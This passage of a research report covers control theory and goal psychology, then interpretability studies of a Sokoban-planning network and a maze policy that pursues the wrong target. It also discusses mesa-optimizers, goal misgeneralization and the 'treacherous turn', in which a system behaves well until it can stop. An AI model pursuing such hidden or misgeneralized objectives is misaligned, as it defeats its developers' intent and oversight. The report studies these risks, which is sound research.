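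Taylor and Moore disagree about where in the hierarchy imagination occurs. Taylor places planning at the program level and regards it as conscious, while Moore argues that a loop at any level could run a "what if" simulation. Taylor finds it hard to solve a problem and act quickly at the same time, and infers that planning and acting interfere with each other, but says he knows of no experimental evidence for this. He also uses the world model "without further enquiry into its mechanism". The imagination connection is still only a diagram, and it is hard to see what measurement would count against it, whereas the loop fitted to people's tracking had four measurable parameters.

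### Two goals for one variable

An errand can also stall because a person wants two incompatible things. Morris and colleagues mention a client who wanted both to let her daughter do normal things and to keep her safe, and who was reluctant to let her leave the house. In Powers's theory, a conflict arises when two loops control the same variable with different reference values.

Take two loops of gain 99, one with a reference value of 20 and the other with 10. Both outputs and any disturbance add up to the variable they share:

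p = 99(20 − p) + 99(10 − p) + d

Without a disturbance, 199p = 2,970, so p is about 14.9. The first loop's output is about 502 and the second's is about −488. These outputs almost cancel, and each loop still has an error of about 5. Either loop alone would have brought the variable close to its own reference value with an output of no more than 20. Raising both gains to 199, which would improve either loop alone, roughly doubles the opposing outputs and hardly moves p.

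As long as nothing limits the outputs, the two loops hold the variable very steady. A disturbance of 10 moves it by only 0.05, half as far as it would with one loop. In a passage quoted in *Behavior*, Powers wrote that the two loops act like a single system with a "virtual reference level" between the real ones. Taylor compares them to the teams in a tug of war, whose rope resists a sideways push because it is pulled from both ends. He argues that mild conflict may help keep a hierarchy stable.

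Muscles and other real outputs have limits, however. Suppose that neither loop can produce an output beyond 100 in either direction.

| Disturbance | One loop, reference 20 | Two loops, no limit | Two loops, limit of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19.80 | 14.92 | 10.9 |
| 12 | 19.92 | 14.98 | 12 |
| 15 | 19.95 | 15.00 | 15 |
| 18 | 19.98 | 15.02 | 18 |
| 30 | 20.10 | 15.08 | 19.1 |

Between about 11 and 19, both loops produce their maximum output in opposite directions. These outputs cancel, so only the disturbance moves the variable. Powers called this range a dead zone. Control returns only near the edges, where one loop's error is small enough that its output drops and the other loop pushes the variable back toward the middle.

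Powers's example was a man who wants to be nice but also strong and self-sufficient. Most of the time he is neither, and his attitude drifts with events. If people coax him into smiling, he feels manipulated and makes a cutting remark. If unfair treatment makes him defend himself, he feels remorse at his first strong words and softens them with an apologetic giggle. The description fits the arithmetic, but Powers chose it to fit, and it would fit other theories of mixed feelings about as well. In the therapy built on this account, including the group course described by Morris and colleagues, people turn their attention to the conflict so that reorganization can change the goals behind it.

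Conflict is also a poor way to choose between actions. If one of the woman's loops pulled her toward the southern road and another toward the northern one, the compromise would be to drive straight ahead, into the barrier. A switch that let the stronger loop shut off the weaker would avoid this, but it would select the loop with the larger output at that moment, whether or not that loop's route would get her to the pharmacy before six.

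### Goals that people raise for themselves

Like Powers, George Miller, Eugene Galanter and Karl Pribram brought feedback loops to psychology in 1960. Their book about plans described a unit they called TOTE, for test, operate, test, exit. A man hammering a nail, for example, tests whether it sticks out, strikes it if it does, tests again and stops when it is flush. TOTE became much better known than Powers's loop. It suits tasks that end, such as hammering a nail or running an errand, but a driver who wants to stay at 65 miles per hour has to keep controlling her speed after she reaches it.

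Charles Carver and Michael Scheier developed the best-known later version. They kept the hierarchy of loops and added a second kind of loop, which monitors how fast the first is reducing its error. The person feels good if progress is faster than a reference rate and bad if it is slower. Theobald, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How (much) do people revise their goals after success and failure?*, explain the theory with a student who has ten days to summarize 70 pages, or seven pages a day. If she does ten on the first day, she can ease off to 6.7 a day for the remaining nine days. If she does four, she has to raise her daily goal to 7.3.

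Edwin Locke, who had spent decades studying how goals affect work, attacked this whole family of theories in *Goal Theory vs. Control Theory* (1991). He argued that if people mainly wanted to remove discrepancies between their goals and their performance, the easiest way would be to lower their goals to whatever they had already achieved, or to have none. Instead, they set harder goals. Locke quoted the psychologist Albert Bandura, who held that people create a discrepancy by adopting a challenge and then work to reduce it. After they succeed, they usually set a higher standard and start again.

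The first half of this argument doesn't apply to Powers's version, because a loop in his hierarchy can't lower its own reference value any more than a thermostat can turn its own dial. The hierarchy also routinely creates discrepancies. In the first section, for instance, the driver's distance loop created an error in her speed loop by raising the speed loop's reference value.

Locke anticipated this reply and made a better objection, that higher loops only push the problem back a step. If a runner aims for a faster time because a higher loop controls improvement, one can still ask why she wants to improve, and at the top of the hierarchy there is no higher loop to explain the goal. Powers could point to reorganization and to inherited reference values for things like blood glucose. Those explain why she eats, but they are very far from explaining why she wants to run ten kilometers in under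 50 minutes.

The disagreement led to experiments. In *Prevalence and prediction of positive discrepancy creation*, participants completed several trials with four intellectual tasks, doing as many or as few problems as they liked. Setting goals above past performance was "not uncommon", even after long experience with the tasks. This counts against the claim that people continually reduce the gap between their goals and their past performance.

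Theobald and colleagues have since combined 28 studies and found that people raised their goals after success and lowered them after failure. Bandura predicted this, whereas Carver and Scheier's theory mainly predicts the opposite for goals like the student's daily pages. The gap between goal and performance correlated .51 with the size of the revision. Some of this correlation may come from how the two are calculated. If a study subtracts the old goal from the performance to get the gap, and from the new goal to get the revision, the correlation will be about .5 even when all three numbers just vary at random around a person's usual level. Experiments that assign success and failure at random don't have this problem.

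Theobald and colleagues also explain why each theory might be right in different situations. The student's pages add up to a fixed total, so extra work today reduces what remains for tomorrow. Someone learning 30 French words a day has no such total, and if 30 proves easy, she can try 40. Earlier research has mostly studied goals without a fixed total. In a 1982 study of goals that did have one, some students raised their goals after failing, as the feedback theory predicts. A fair test would give the same people both kinds of goal, with the same feedback.

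### Does confidence reduce effort?

Jeffrey Vancouver, a psychologist at Ohio University, defended the feedback view. Bandura had argued that self-efficacy, a person's belief in her ability to do a task, improves performance. Vancouver predicted that it could also reduce performance, because if people work until they perceive that they have reached a goal, someone who overestimates her progress will stop too soon.

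For example, suppose a student knows 60 terms, wants to know 90 for an exam, and learns ten an hour. If she estimates her speed correctly, she plans three hours of study. If she believes she learns 15 an hour, she plans two hours and ends up knowing only 80 terms. If she believes she learns two an hour, she expects to need 15 hours, and she may give up and plan none. Confidence therefore helps her take on the goal but then reduces the effort she puts into it.

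Vancouver and colleagues tested the second part with the game Mastermind, in which players work out a hidden pattern of colors from the feedback on each guess. Vancouver reports in *Response to Bandura* that players who were more confident on average also did better on average, with a correlation of .54. But when the researchers followed the same player from game to game, higher confidence went with worse performance. Vancouver attributes this to confident players thinking less carefully about the feedback, so he and his colleagues also counted players' logical errors in a later study.

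The two results are compatible. Skilled players are usually more confident than unskilled ones, which produces the positive correlation. But a skilled player can still become careless after a good game. Vancouver argues that comparisons between people can't show that confidence improves performance, because good performance also makes people confident.

Bandura and Locke replied in *Negative self-efficacy and goal effects revisited* (2003) that evidence from many kinds of study shows that confidence and personal goals improve performance. Bandura later listed 20 faults in Vancouver's experiments. Vancouver counts 15 as false or mostly false and the other five as true but trivial. For example, Bandura objected that Mastermind is a guessing game. Vancouver answered that players differed consistently in how well they did, which could not happen if the results were pure luck. He added that the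 researchers had left out games won on the first guess.

One of the complaints deserves more weight. In the first Mastermind study, players who reported higher goals before a game also did worse in it, which neither theory predicts. Vancouver suspected they were reporting what they expected to achieve rather than what they were aiming for. When he assigned the goals himself, harder goals improved performance, but higher self-reported goals were still associated with worse results. In the next studies, he did not ask players about their goals. His explanation is plausible, but a theory about goals is better supported when researchers can measure them.

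In another study, Vancouver asked students, usually two days before an exam, what grade they would get if they took it immediately and how long they planned to study. This is closer to ordinary life than a color game, but the study relied on the students' own reports of their study time. Beck and Schmidt (2015) add two studies in which a negative link between confidence and effort can be adaptive. That makes sense for anyone with several tasks, because a student who studies less for a subject she knows well has more time for one she doesn't.

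By then the argument was more about when confidence reduces effort than whether it can. Vancouver points out that both theories expect confident people to accept harder goals. *Computational Model of Self-Efficacy's Various Effects on Performance* (Vancouver and Purl, 2017) presents a single model that covers both the positive and the negative effects. A working model improves on verbal argument because it has to produce a definite result under given conditions. Those conditions also matter more, since a theory that allows effects in both directions is useful only if it predicts which one will occur.

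### Can enough loops explain anything?

Critics have long suspected that the theory's upper levels can be made to fit any behavior. *Book Review* uses Lenin as an example. If he controls for communism, hiding his pen and paper should make him do more of some other communist activity. But if he doesn't, a supporter of the theory can conclude that he was really controlling his social status, which he could also have pursued by becoming a rock star.

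The Test for the Controlled Variable works by elimination, so rejecting one variable and trying another isn't a fault in itself. But researchers studying fly balls had a short list of variables and could calculate how a fielder controlling each one would run, whereas the list of variables Lenin might be controlling is endless. The theory also doesn't specify how strongly or how soon he should resist a disturbance, so even a month of idleness might only mean that the loop is slow.

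The objection is weaker when someone names two variables in advance and finds a disturbance that affects them differently. The woman at the barrier may be controlling whether her neighbor has the medicine or whether she has kept her word. If the neighbor calls to say that someone else has already brought it, the first hypothesis predicts that the woman will turn around, while the second predicts that she will still want to do something for the neighbor. Her response would test only which goal she has.

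Locke raised a related complaint about a nonmechanical version of control theory that Howard Klein published in 1989. By his count, 15 of its hypotheses or parts of hypotheses came from goal theory, eight from expectancy theory, which explains choices by their expected value, and several more from other theories. "Where, in all this, is control theory?" he asked. The same question applies to Powers's upper levels, since many theories include broad goals that govern narrower ones. Morris and colleagues point out that the way each level acts on the one below is specific to Powers. Experiments on arm movements and key presses have tested parts of this idea, but for promises and errands it mostly remains a way of redescribing what people do.

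More generally, the redescription always works because any rule for choosing actions, including a planner's, can be turned into a perception to control. The perceptual signal is 1 when the person is following the rule and 0 when she isn't, and its reference value is 1. All the difficulty then lies in the function that computes the perception, and Moore notes that Powers wrote rather little about how such functions work. A loop could control the perception of being on the fastest route to the pharmacy, but it would first have to compare the routes to compute that perception.

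## A Sokoban network that learned to plan

Nobody can look inside the woman at the barrier to see whether she compares the two routes, but researchers have examined the inside of a small neural network in unusual detail. The network plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which one wrong push can make a level impossible to finish.

### A push that cannot be undone

In Sokoban, the player walks up, down, left or right around a warehouse and has to get every box onto a target. Walking into a box pushes it one square if the square behind it is free. The player can't pull a box or push two at once. In this position, # is a wall, @ the player, $ the box and the dot the target.

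```
#######
#  ####
#@$ #.#
#     #
#     #
#######
```

The box is three squares from the target, counting along rows and columns and ignoring walls. The player can walk around the box and push it in any of four directions.

| First push | Distance afterward | Still solvable? |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 2 | no |
| Left | 4 | no |
| Up | 4 | no |
| Down | 4 | yes |

A loop that controlled the distance, with a reference value of zero, would push right, because no other push reduces the error. The box would then be in a corner, with walls above it and to its right. To push it down or left, the player would have to stand inside a wall, so the error would stay at 2 forever, whatever the loop's gain.

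The solution is to push the box down, then right three times, then up. The distance rises to 4 before it falls to zero, so solving the level requires taking a detour as well as avoiding permanent mistakes. A loop that tolerated a temporary increase could still fail, because three different pushes raise the distance to the same value, 4, and two of them make the level unsolvable. A higher loop could supply the right series of positions as reference values, but something would have to find that series first. Trial and error can't find it within a single attempt, because the first bad push ends the attempt.

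### Extra time before the first move

In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (2019), Guez, Mirza and colleagues trained a network on 900,000 Sokoban levels with four boxes each. They used model-free reinforcement learning, which makes a move more likely if it leads to more reward than expected. The network received 10 points for finishing a level, 1 for putting a box on a target and −1 for taking one off, with a small penalty for every step. They did not build in a simulator of the game or a method for comparing moves.

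Each of the network's three layers stores 32 numbers for every square on the board. The network updates each square mainly from the numbers at that square and its neighbors, using the same weights everywhere on the board. Before each move, it runs through the three layers three times, and each run is called a tick. The network is recurrent, meaning it carries the stored numbers over from one move to the next.

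After a billion steps of training, the network solved 99 percent of new levels from the easiest set. Guez and colleagues then made trained networks stand still for up to ten steps before their first move. The board didn't change, so the networks received no new information, but they did about 5 percent better on levels of medium difficulty. A simpler recurrent network did not improve.

Guez and colleagues took a behaviorist view, in which a system plans if it copes with new situations, learns from little data and makes good use of extra time. This is too loose a test of search, because a tracking loop also does better when it has time to settle. But later work makes the effect of extra time on this network look more like planning. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, trained a similar network and picked out the levels it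 solved only when given six extra steps. Without those steps, it put the first box on a target about four steps too early.

The network also gives itself extra time to plan. Early in a level, it often walks in a circle without touching a box, although every step reduces its reward. Forcing it to stand still for six steps removed about three quarters of these early circles. When the researchers retrained it with a "do nothing" action that carried a smaller penalty than walking, it stood still more and walked in circles less. Training had evidently rewarded the network for delaying before a push that it might not be able to undo.

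### Reading a plan and changing it

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) looked for the plan inside a network of the same design. They define planning as forming plans, evaluating them by predicting their consequences, and acting on them.

The researchers used linear probes, which predict something about a square by multiplying the numbers stored there by fixed weights and adding up the results. One kind of probe predicted whether the player would later step onto the square, and from which side, and the other predicted whether a box would later leave it, and in which direction. Both did far better than probes that received only the picture of the board. When the researchers gave the network five extra steps (15 ticks), the predictions improved over those ticks, as expected if the network was still planning.

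A probe can pick up information that a network never uses, so Bush and colleagues also changed the stored numbers. They built levels that could be solved by a short route or a long one, and the network normally took the short one. They then added the probe's pattern for "never" to the squares of the short route, and its pattern for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. The table shows how often the network solved the level by the long route after this change, and how often it did so after random patterns of similar size were added instead.

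| Layer changed | Player's route | Random pattern | Box's route | Random pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The researchers specified only the start of the longer route, and the network completed it. Early in training, the network's ability to benefit from extra time also increased as the probes became more accurate.

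The evidence that the network evaluates its plans is weaker. It comes from examples in which the decoded plan first follows a route that looks promising, then changes to one that works. The interventions also used simple, handmade levels. On standard hard levels, Taufeeque and colleagues could change a box's direction in 49.3 percent of attempts on average. The rate was 82.5 percent when they counted an attempt as successful if at least one direction that didn't obviously trap the box worked. The network mostly resisted changes that would have trapped a box, which a system that only carried out a stored instruction would not have done.

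Even so, the 2024 study concluded, with low confidence, that the network does not search. It did not find a stored value for each competing plan. The benefit of extra time also did not match the number of positions that A*, a standard search program, had to examine.

### How the network stores a path

In a follow-up that examined the weights themselves, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, found that one can read the plan without a probe. The three layers contain 96 grids of numbers, called channels. Of these, 59 are path channels, which record future movements. In a "box right" channel, for example, a high value on a square means that a box on that square will get pushed right. An idealized set of path channels for the position above would look like this, with each arrow standing for a high value in the channel for that direction:

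```
#######
#  ####
#@v #.#
# >>>^#
#     #
#######
```

The arrows aren't numbered, because the box's position determines which arrow applies next. This would cause trouble if two boxes had to cross the same square in different directions. The network avoids the problem by storing the later move in separate long-term channels, which cover moves roughly 10 to 50 steps away. The short-term channel for the earlier move suppresses the later move. Once the player has made the earlier move, the suppression stops and the later move passes into its own short-term channel.

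To turn paths into actions, the network uses other channels to copy each planned push to the square behind the box, where the player has to stand. Another set of channels picks out the arrow on the player's current square, and the network moves the player in that direction.

Taufeeque and colleagues tested their labels by erasing what channels carried over from earlier ticks while letting them respond to the current board. The network's solve rate on medium-difficulty levels fell by 57.6 percent when they erased the 59 path channels and by 10.5 percent when they erased the other 37. Erasing 37 random path channels still lowered it by 41.3 percent, so the number of channels doesn't fully explain the difference. In another test, changing the box channels directly produced a chosen alternative move 86.3 percent of the time.

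### How paths grow, fail and compete

The network builds a path from both ends. Its small grids of weights, called kernels, determine how the values on one square affect the squares around it. Some kernels respond to the picture of the board and place the first few arrows next to boxes and targets. Others, called plan extension kernels, lengthen the existing path. If a "right" arrow is on a square, a forward kernel adds another on the square to its right, and a backward kernel adds one to its left. In the drawing, a path could grow forward from the box and backward from the target until the two parts met.

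Separate kernels add turns. Their weights are smaller than those of the straight kernels, so a path tends to continue straight until negative values from a wall, box or target stop it.

These kernels contain part of a world model, since they represent where a push would move a box. The theorem from the section on walking robots didn't guarantee this, because it covers agents that can pursue many different goals. But the kernels alone can't solve the position above. A path that goes right and then turns down looks clear for the box, and fails only because the player would have to stand inside a wall. The network needs another check to reject such turns. Taufeeque and colleagues mention heuristics for preventing deadlocks, but their account of the kernels mainly covers the box's path.

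The same kernels also remove paths that fail. In one test level, a path growing backward from the target reached a junction where it could go straight or turn. It went straight, turned at a wall and ran into another wall. The negative value at that wall spread back along the path, because the extension kernels pass on negative values as well as positive ones. This weakened the path at the junction, so the other branch grew instead and joined the part coming from the box.

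Taufeeque and colleagues checked this by making the negative values near the wall positive. The network then drew its path straight through the wall. They repeated the test across 512 levels, on cases where part of a plan had suddenly weakened next to a negative value. Making that value positive prevented the weakening in 85.1 percent of cases for long-term channels, but only 48.9 percent for short-term ones. Negative values in the short-term channels have other functions besides suppressing blocked paths.

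When two paths would both work, a winner-takes-all mechanism selects one. On each square, every short-term direction strengthens itself and weakens the others. Suppose that "down" has a value of 0.52 and "right" has 0.50, and that at each tick

new value = 1.5 × own value − 0.5 × rival's value

After one tick the values are 0.53 and 0.49. The gap doubles with each tick, so after five ticks they are 0.83 and 0.19, and at the sixth "right" falls below zero. These weights are invented, but the network's kernels have the same pattern. In a level with two equally good paths, the slightly stronger one soon eliminated the other. When the researchers cut the connections between the two directions, both paths remained.

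The account also made it possible to fix a failure. Values fade along very long paths, and the network, which had trained only on 10-by-10 boards, failed on a 40-by-40 version of the level with the junction. Multiplying the weights of the kernels that maintain and extend the plan by 1.2 let it solve that level.

Four more networks trained from different random starting points developed the same kinds of channels and kernels. Taufeeque and colleagues can't yet explain how the network decides when to switch from one box to another, or why a small change to an obstacle sometimes changes its choice of path. They also studied only one network design and one game.

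Look-ahead also occurs in Leela Chess Zero. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues decoded the network's best move two turns ahead with 92 percent accuracy (*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, 2024). Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek found that its late layers sometimes override a correct solution, and they recovered 71.7 percent of such solutions by counteracting a learned preference for safe play (*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, 2025). In language models from three families, Ma and Rui could decode a couplet's coming rhyme at the end of its first line, but only Gemma-3-27B relied on the information stored there (*Where's the Plan?*, 2026). Sion cautions that decoding a possible future does not show that a model simulated it, and that a failed probe, like the one Sion tried on unchosen paths, does not show that the model lacks such a representation (*Before the Choice*,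 2026).

### The case for a mesa-optimizer

Taufeeque and colleagues argue that the Sokoban network is a mesa-optimizer, a trained model that searches in pursuit of an internal objective. They list four parts that a search algorithm needs: a representation of states, a model of what actions do, a rule for which possibilities to explore, and a way to value the results. In their view, the path channels and extension kernels supply the first three.

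The fourth is the most debatable. They propose that the values in the path channels also measure how good each path is. Targets add positive values, obstacles add negative ones, and the network chooses the strongest path. This would explain why the 2024 study found no separate value for each plan.

The researchers also show that this internal measure differs from the reward. Each step in training reduced the reward by 0.1 points, so a shorter path is better. They started the network with two partly built paths, one 13 squares long and one 7, each with two squares left to fill. The network chose the longer one. It chose the shorter one when the longer path had three squares left and the shorter path had two. The network therefore favors the path that connects first and most strongly. The difference rarely matters in ordinary play because short paths usually connect first.

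In the conference talk *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues called the network a "concrete example of a mesa-optimizer", but described what they had found as only "sort of a value function". *Pacing Outside the Box*, a forum post from the same project, warns that the network may not behave as a utility maximizer. *A recurrent CNN finds maze paths by filling dead ends* similarly describes a simpler network as "technically a learned optimizer", but one that can pursue only a very limited range of goals.

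The Sokoban network is a mesa-optimizer if path strength counts as a represented objective. But the objective is built into the same kernels that produce the paths, and nobody has shown that the network could use its search for anything except getting boxes to targets. People who worry about mesa-optimizers usually mean systems that could apply their planning to many ends. This network is much closer to a route finder whose preferences differ slightly from those its training rewarded.

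### Search, feedback or both

The network's path-building meets the definition of search used here, at least for parts of a plan. Several possible paths exist at once, walls and targets strengthen or weaken these paths, and one survives. Abandoning a path uses only computing time, unlike in the driver's trials on snow, because no box has moved yet. The search is unusual because the network extends and prunes pieces of path all over the board at the same time, rather than listing complete plans and scoring them one after another.

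The winner-takes-all step also differs from a control loop because each direction strengthens itself, which is positive feedback. It resembles the switch that would let the stronger of the woman's two loops shut off the weaker. In the network, however, a blocked path weakens before the player acts on it, so a path's strength carries some information about its outcome.

Once the path exists, it may guide the moves much as a reference value guides a loop, though the experiments described here did not test this interpretation. The network receives the board again before every move. The arrow on the box's square indicates where the box should be next, the player pushes until it is there, and the updated board then erases the arrow. On this reading, search supplies a series of reference positions and feedback brings the box to each one, as in the woman's drive along the ring road.

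One difficulty is that the channels store directions of movement, whereas Powers's higher loops specify perceptions and lower loops produce the actions. The two are hard to tell apart in Sokoban because a push always moves the box one square. Another difficulty is that the network changes its plan while carrying it out. When Taufeeque and colleagues stopped forcing a poor plan on the network in the 2024 study, it usually formed a better one and followed it. Reference values in a hierarchy can also change at any time, so this doesn't refute the reading, but it means that the network is still building the path while following it.

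To help separate these two possibilities, researchers could introduce a disturbance by moving a box one square off its path in the middle of a level, to a place from which the player could either push it back or take an equally short new route. If the network regularly pushed the box back, the old path would be acting as a reference value. If it chose the new route just as often, the path would be more like a temporary record of the latest search.

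## A maze network and where goals lie in trained policies

Every Sokoban level has the same goal, which makes it hard to separate a Sokoban network's goal from its skill. Researchers had a better chance of separating the two in a maze-solving network, because it sometimes navigated skillfully to the wrong place.

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, examined a network that other researchers had trained to move a mouse through a maze to a piece of cheese. Before each move, the network receives a picture of the whole maze, and it has no memory of earlier moves. During training, it received 10 points for reaching the cheese, which was always in the five-by-five block of squares at the top right. When the cheese was elsewhere, the mouse sometimes found it and sometimes headed for the top-right corner instead. This is goal misgeneralization,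 in which a model stays skillful in new conditions but uses its skill for something its developers did not intend.

In these mazes, only one path connects any two squares, so the mouse has to choose between the cheese and the corner only at the "decision square", where the paths to them split. In about 5,000 mazes with such a square, the mouse reached the cheese 71.4 percent of the time. Mini and colleagues correctly predicted the outcome in 82.4 percent of mazes from three distances: the straight-line distance from the cheese to the corner, the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese, and the number of steps from the decision square to the cheese.

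The influence of the straight-line distance between the decision square and the cheese is surprising, because a planner that aimed to reach its reward soon would consider only the number of steps. Mini and colleagues conclude that the cheese attracts the mouse partly by looking close. The evidence is thin, since leaving that distance out lowers the accuracy only to 81.7 percent. The distance had no effect in three of the 13 networks they compared, and the opposite effect in one.

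The mouse takes detours, because walls often force it to move away from the cheese first. But in a maze with only one path to each square, it doesn't have to compare routes, and it can undo a wrong turn by walking back.

### Channels that follow the cheese

A layer about halfway through the network has 128 channels, each a 16 by 16 grid of numbers. Mini and colleagues looked at pictures of these channels and found 11 with high values wherever the cheese was. They then replaced the values in those 11 channels with values from a different maze. The mouse's most likely move at the decision square changed in 11 percent of 200 mazes when the cheese was in the same place in both mazes, and in 40 percent when it was in a different place. The channels therefore carry mostly the cheese's location, along with some other information.

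The researchers could also redirect the mouse by changing one of 32,768 numbers. When they set one value in channel 55 to 5.5, the mouse often ignored the real cheese and went to the matching part of the maze. To measure how well this worked, they removed the cheese, aimed the edit at each square in turn, and calculated the average probability per step that the mouse would go straight there. In 13-by-13 mazes, this average was 0.647 when they edited channel 55 and 0.695 when they edited all 11 channels.

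These scores make the edits look more reliable than they are. If every step of a ten-step path had a probability of 0.647, the mouse would go straight to its target only 1.3 percent of the time, though it might still get there after wandering. The edits worked less well for squares farther from the route to the top-right corner. Placing real cheese on a square worked better than either edit, so other parts of the network must also track the cheese.

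Channel 55 may be a perceptual signal rather than a reference value. Moving its peak moves the mouse's destination, as changing a goal would, but a mouse trained to run away from cheese would need a channel like this too. Another experiment also suggests that the channels carry perception. Mini and colleagues recorded the network's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes, with and without cheese in the maze, then subtracted the difference on every move. The mouse became much less likely to turn toward the cheese, and in most of the mazes they show, it behaved as if the cheese were hidden. Adding the difference had no effect, as one would expect if the network already detected the cheese fully.

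The tracking model from earlier in this report shows why the question is hard to settle. There, the perceptual signal is the cursor's position minus the target's, and the reference value is zero, so the error is

0 − (cursor − target) = target − cursor

A loop that perceived only the cursor and used the target's position as its reference value would have the same error. Similarly, the cheese's position could be part of what the network perceives or a reference value for the mouse's position, and the edit to channel 55 would move the mouse either way. The cheese's position could also be neither, because nobody has shown that the network subtracts one position from the other.

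One of the researchers answered a similar objection by arguing that any motivation must consist of mechanical parts, and that a channel that draws the mouse to a place is one of them. That is reasonable, but it doesn't identify which part makes the mouse approach the cheese instead of avoiding it.

### Three places for a goal

A goal could be an explicit reference value, like the setting on a thermostat's dial. Someone who found such a value in a network could change it without changing anything else.

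A goal could also lie in the choice of what is perceived. The Atari controller's top loop perceives the distance between paddle and ball, and its reference value is zero. The goal comes from the choice of that distance, since the reference value alone is almost no guide to what the controller does. If its designers had connected the same loop to the distance between paddle and brick, it would have pursued a different goal. The cheese channels fit this description best, since the edits seem to change where the network perceives cheese.

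Finally, the goal could lie in the wiring, with no separate target anywhere. Demski raises this possibility in *Selection vs Control*, pointing out that a thermostat-like system with many sensors and outputs need not represent its target in any one place. Two formulas for heating a room at temperature T show the difference:

output = 5 × (20 − T)

output = 100 − 5T

The two formulas always give the same output, so both systems stop heating at 20 degrees, but only the first contains the number 20. Changing the 5 to a 4 makes the heating weaker in the first system without moving the target, while in the second it moves the target to 25 degrees. Nobody could tell which formula a system uses by observing it work, so one has to look inside or change a part.

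A follow-up study of the maze network, *localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze solving policy*, found something like this wiring near the output. Several channels in the last convolutional layer push the mouse in one direction. When the values in channel 121 add up to more than 30, the mouse goes up. If the cheese is in its usual region, going up is almost always right. When the cheese was elsewhere, the mouse still went up about 95 percent of the time when the channel was this active, but this usually didn't lead to the cheese.

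The study then tested 1,000 smaller mazes with the cheese in the bottom-right corner. Setting channel 121 to zero raised the share of mazes in which the mouse found the cheese from 40 to 52 percent. The channel only pushes the mouse and doesn't hold a location that one could edit. The study's hypothesis is that the mouse goes wherever the total of many such pushes is larger. However, a push near the output may depend on a target represented earlier in the network, so these channels don't show that the network has no target.

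### Does a policy have to search to be dangerous?

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019), the paper that prompted Demski's essay, counts a system as an optimizer only if it runs a search. In the paper's example, a bottle cap keeps water in a bottle but isn't an optimizer, because its designer, not the cap, did the searching. By the same standard, a trained model that steers without searching is not a mesa-optimizer. Hubinger and colleagues worry that a mesa-optimizer's objective may differ from the one its developers trained it on.

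Suppose all the doors in a set of training mazes are red, and an agent earns a reward for reaching a door. It might learn to look for doors or to look for red things, and nothing in training would reveal which. In a maze where the doors are blue and other objects are red, an agent that had learned to look for red things would skillfully navigate to a red object instead of a door.

This is very close to what the mouse does, but nobody has shown that the maze network searches. A policy can therefore competently pursue the wrong thing without being a known mesa-optimizer. Hubinger and colleagues assumed that search is enough to produce coherent objectives, but they left room for such policies by noting in a footnote that it was unclear whether search is either necessary or sufficient.

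Demski objected that a system might become "agent-like" before it searches. A trained controller could be badly misaligned, although it would not plan a "treacherous turn", in which a system behaves well until it is strong enough to stop behaving well. Demski added that nobody understood these systems well enough to be confident about this.

A later essay by Demski used the name "mesa-controller" for a trained model that steers without search. Such models seemed less worrying at first because they don't use a model of the world to plan. Demski changed position after considering policies that learn while running. For example, researchers could train a network with memory on many different rows of slot machines and then freeze its weights. Given a new row, the network would try several machines and then stay with the one that pays best, so its play would improve even though its weights no longer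 change. Demski worried that such a policy could adapt to new situations in ways a thermostat can't, and perhaps even model the people who trained it.

Critics replied that any good policy responds to what it has observed, just as a Pong player looks at the ball. Demski agreed that the boundary between this and learning is blurry, and gave weather forecasting as an example. If rain always lasts two days, a forecaster only has to know that rule. If the rule changes from month to month, a good forecaster has to keep working out the current one, which looks more and more like learning. Demski came to see the slot-machine experiments as weak evidence, but still expected misaligned objectives inside trained models to be more common than before.

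Another critic argued that "mesa-controller" just means "competent policy". On this view, competent policies can search, learn, do both or do neither, so being a controller is the normal case and needs no special name. Demski was inclined to agree, and suggested limiting the term to policies that steer toward later outcomes instead of just giving a good answer now.

The critic is right if "controller" means anything that reliably gets results, but the term is more informative if it refers to feedback. A spacecraft that fires its engines on a fixed timetable could reach Mars competently as long as nothing pushed it off course, whereas a controller would correct for the push. Calling a policy a controller, rather than just competent, therefore implies that it will correct for disturbances, which researchers can test.

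### Does training favor search?

One argument for expecting mesa-optimizers is that training favors simple solutions, and a short program that searches for good moves can replace an enormous list of them. Vendrov, who writes about AI alignment, answered that this confuses two kinds of simplicity. Programmers like short programs because they are easy to write, but a short program can take a very long time to run. For example, one of the shortest programs for sorting a deck of cards shuffles it until it is in order, which takes about 3.6 million shuffles on average for ten cards.

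Gradient descent, by contrast, adjusts the weights of a network that can do only a fixed amount of computing before each output, perhaps 50 steps in a row. Evaluating each option takes up some of that computing, which the network could have used for a better rule for acting directly. Vendrov concluded that training is less likely to produce a search than a large collection of rules of thumb, or something else that people find hard to picture.

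Some critics thought Vendrov's idea of search was too narrow. People who solve hard problems rarely go through thousands of options. They break a problem into parts and use analogies, which lets them examine only a few candidates. A network could likewise learn rules of thumb that make a small search worthwhile. One critic doubted that rules of thumb could have produced a steam engine without generations of trial and error.

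The Sokoban network is evidence against a strong version of Vendrov's argument. Taufeeque and colleagues found that gradient descent produced path channels in which several routes compete before the player moves. The network had limited computation, but it could carry unfinished work from one move to the next, and planning helped because a wrong push can be permanent. The maze network had no memory and could undo its mistakes, so it had less opportunity to search and less to gain from searching. Vendrov's argument works better as a reason to ask how much computation a policy can do than as a general prediction about trained networks.

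### Umbrellas for an overlit street

If many trained policies are controllers, it matters how controllers fail. Vaniver recalled a conversation in which someone suggested that an AI system in charge of street lighting might destroy the sun to keep the street from getting too bright. Vaniver replied that it might buy some umbrellas instead. A simple feedback loop's effort is proportional to its error, so a slightly overlit street would get a slight response. A maximizer looks for the option with the highest score, and the size of the error doesn't limit its effort.

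The equations from the first section show how far this goes. Suppose that the street should have 20 lux of light, about the level of good street lighting, and that the midday sun provides 100,000. With a gain of G, the street ends up with

(20G + 100,000) / (1 + G)

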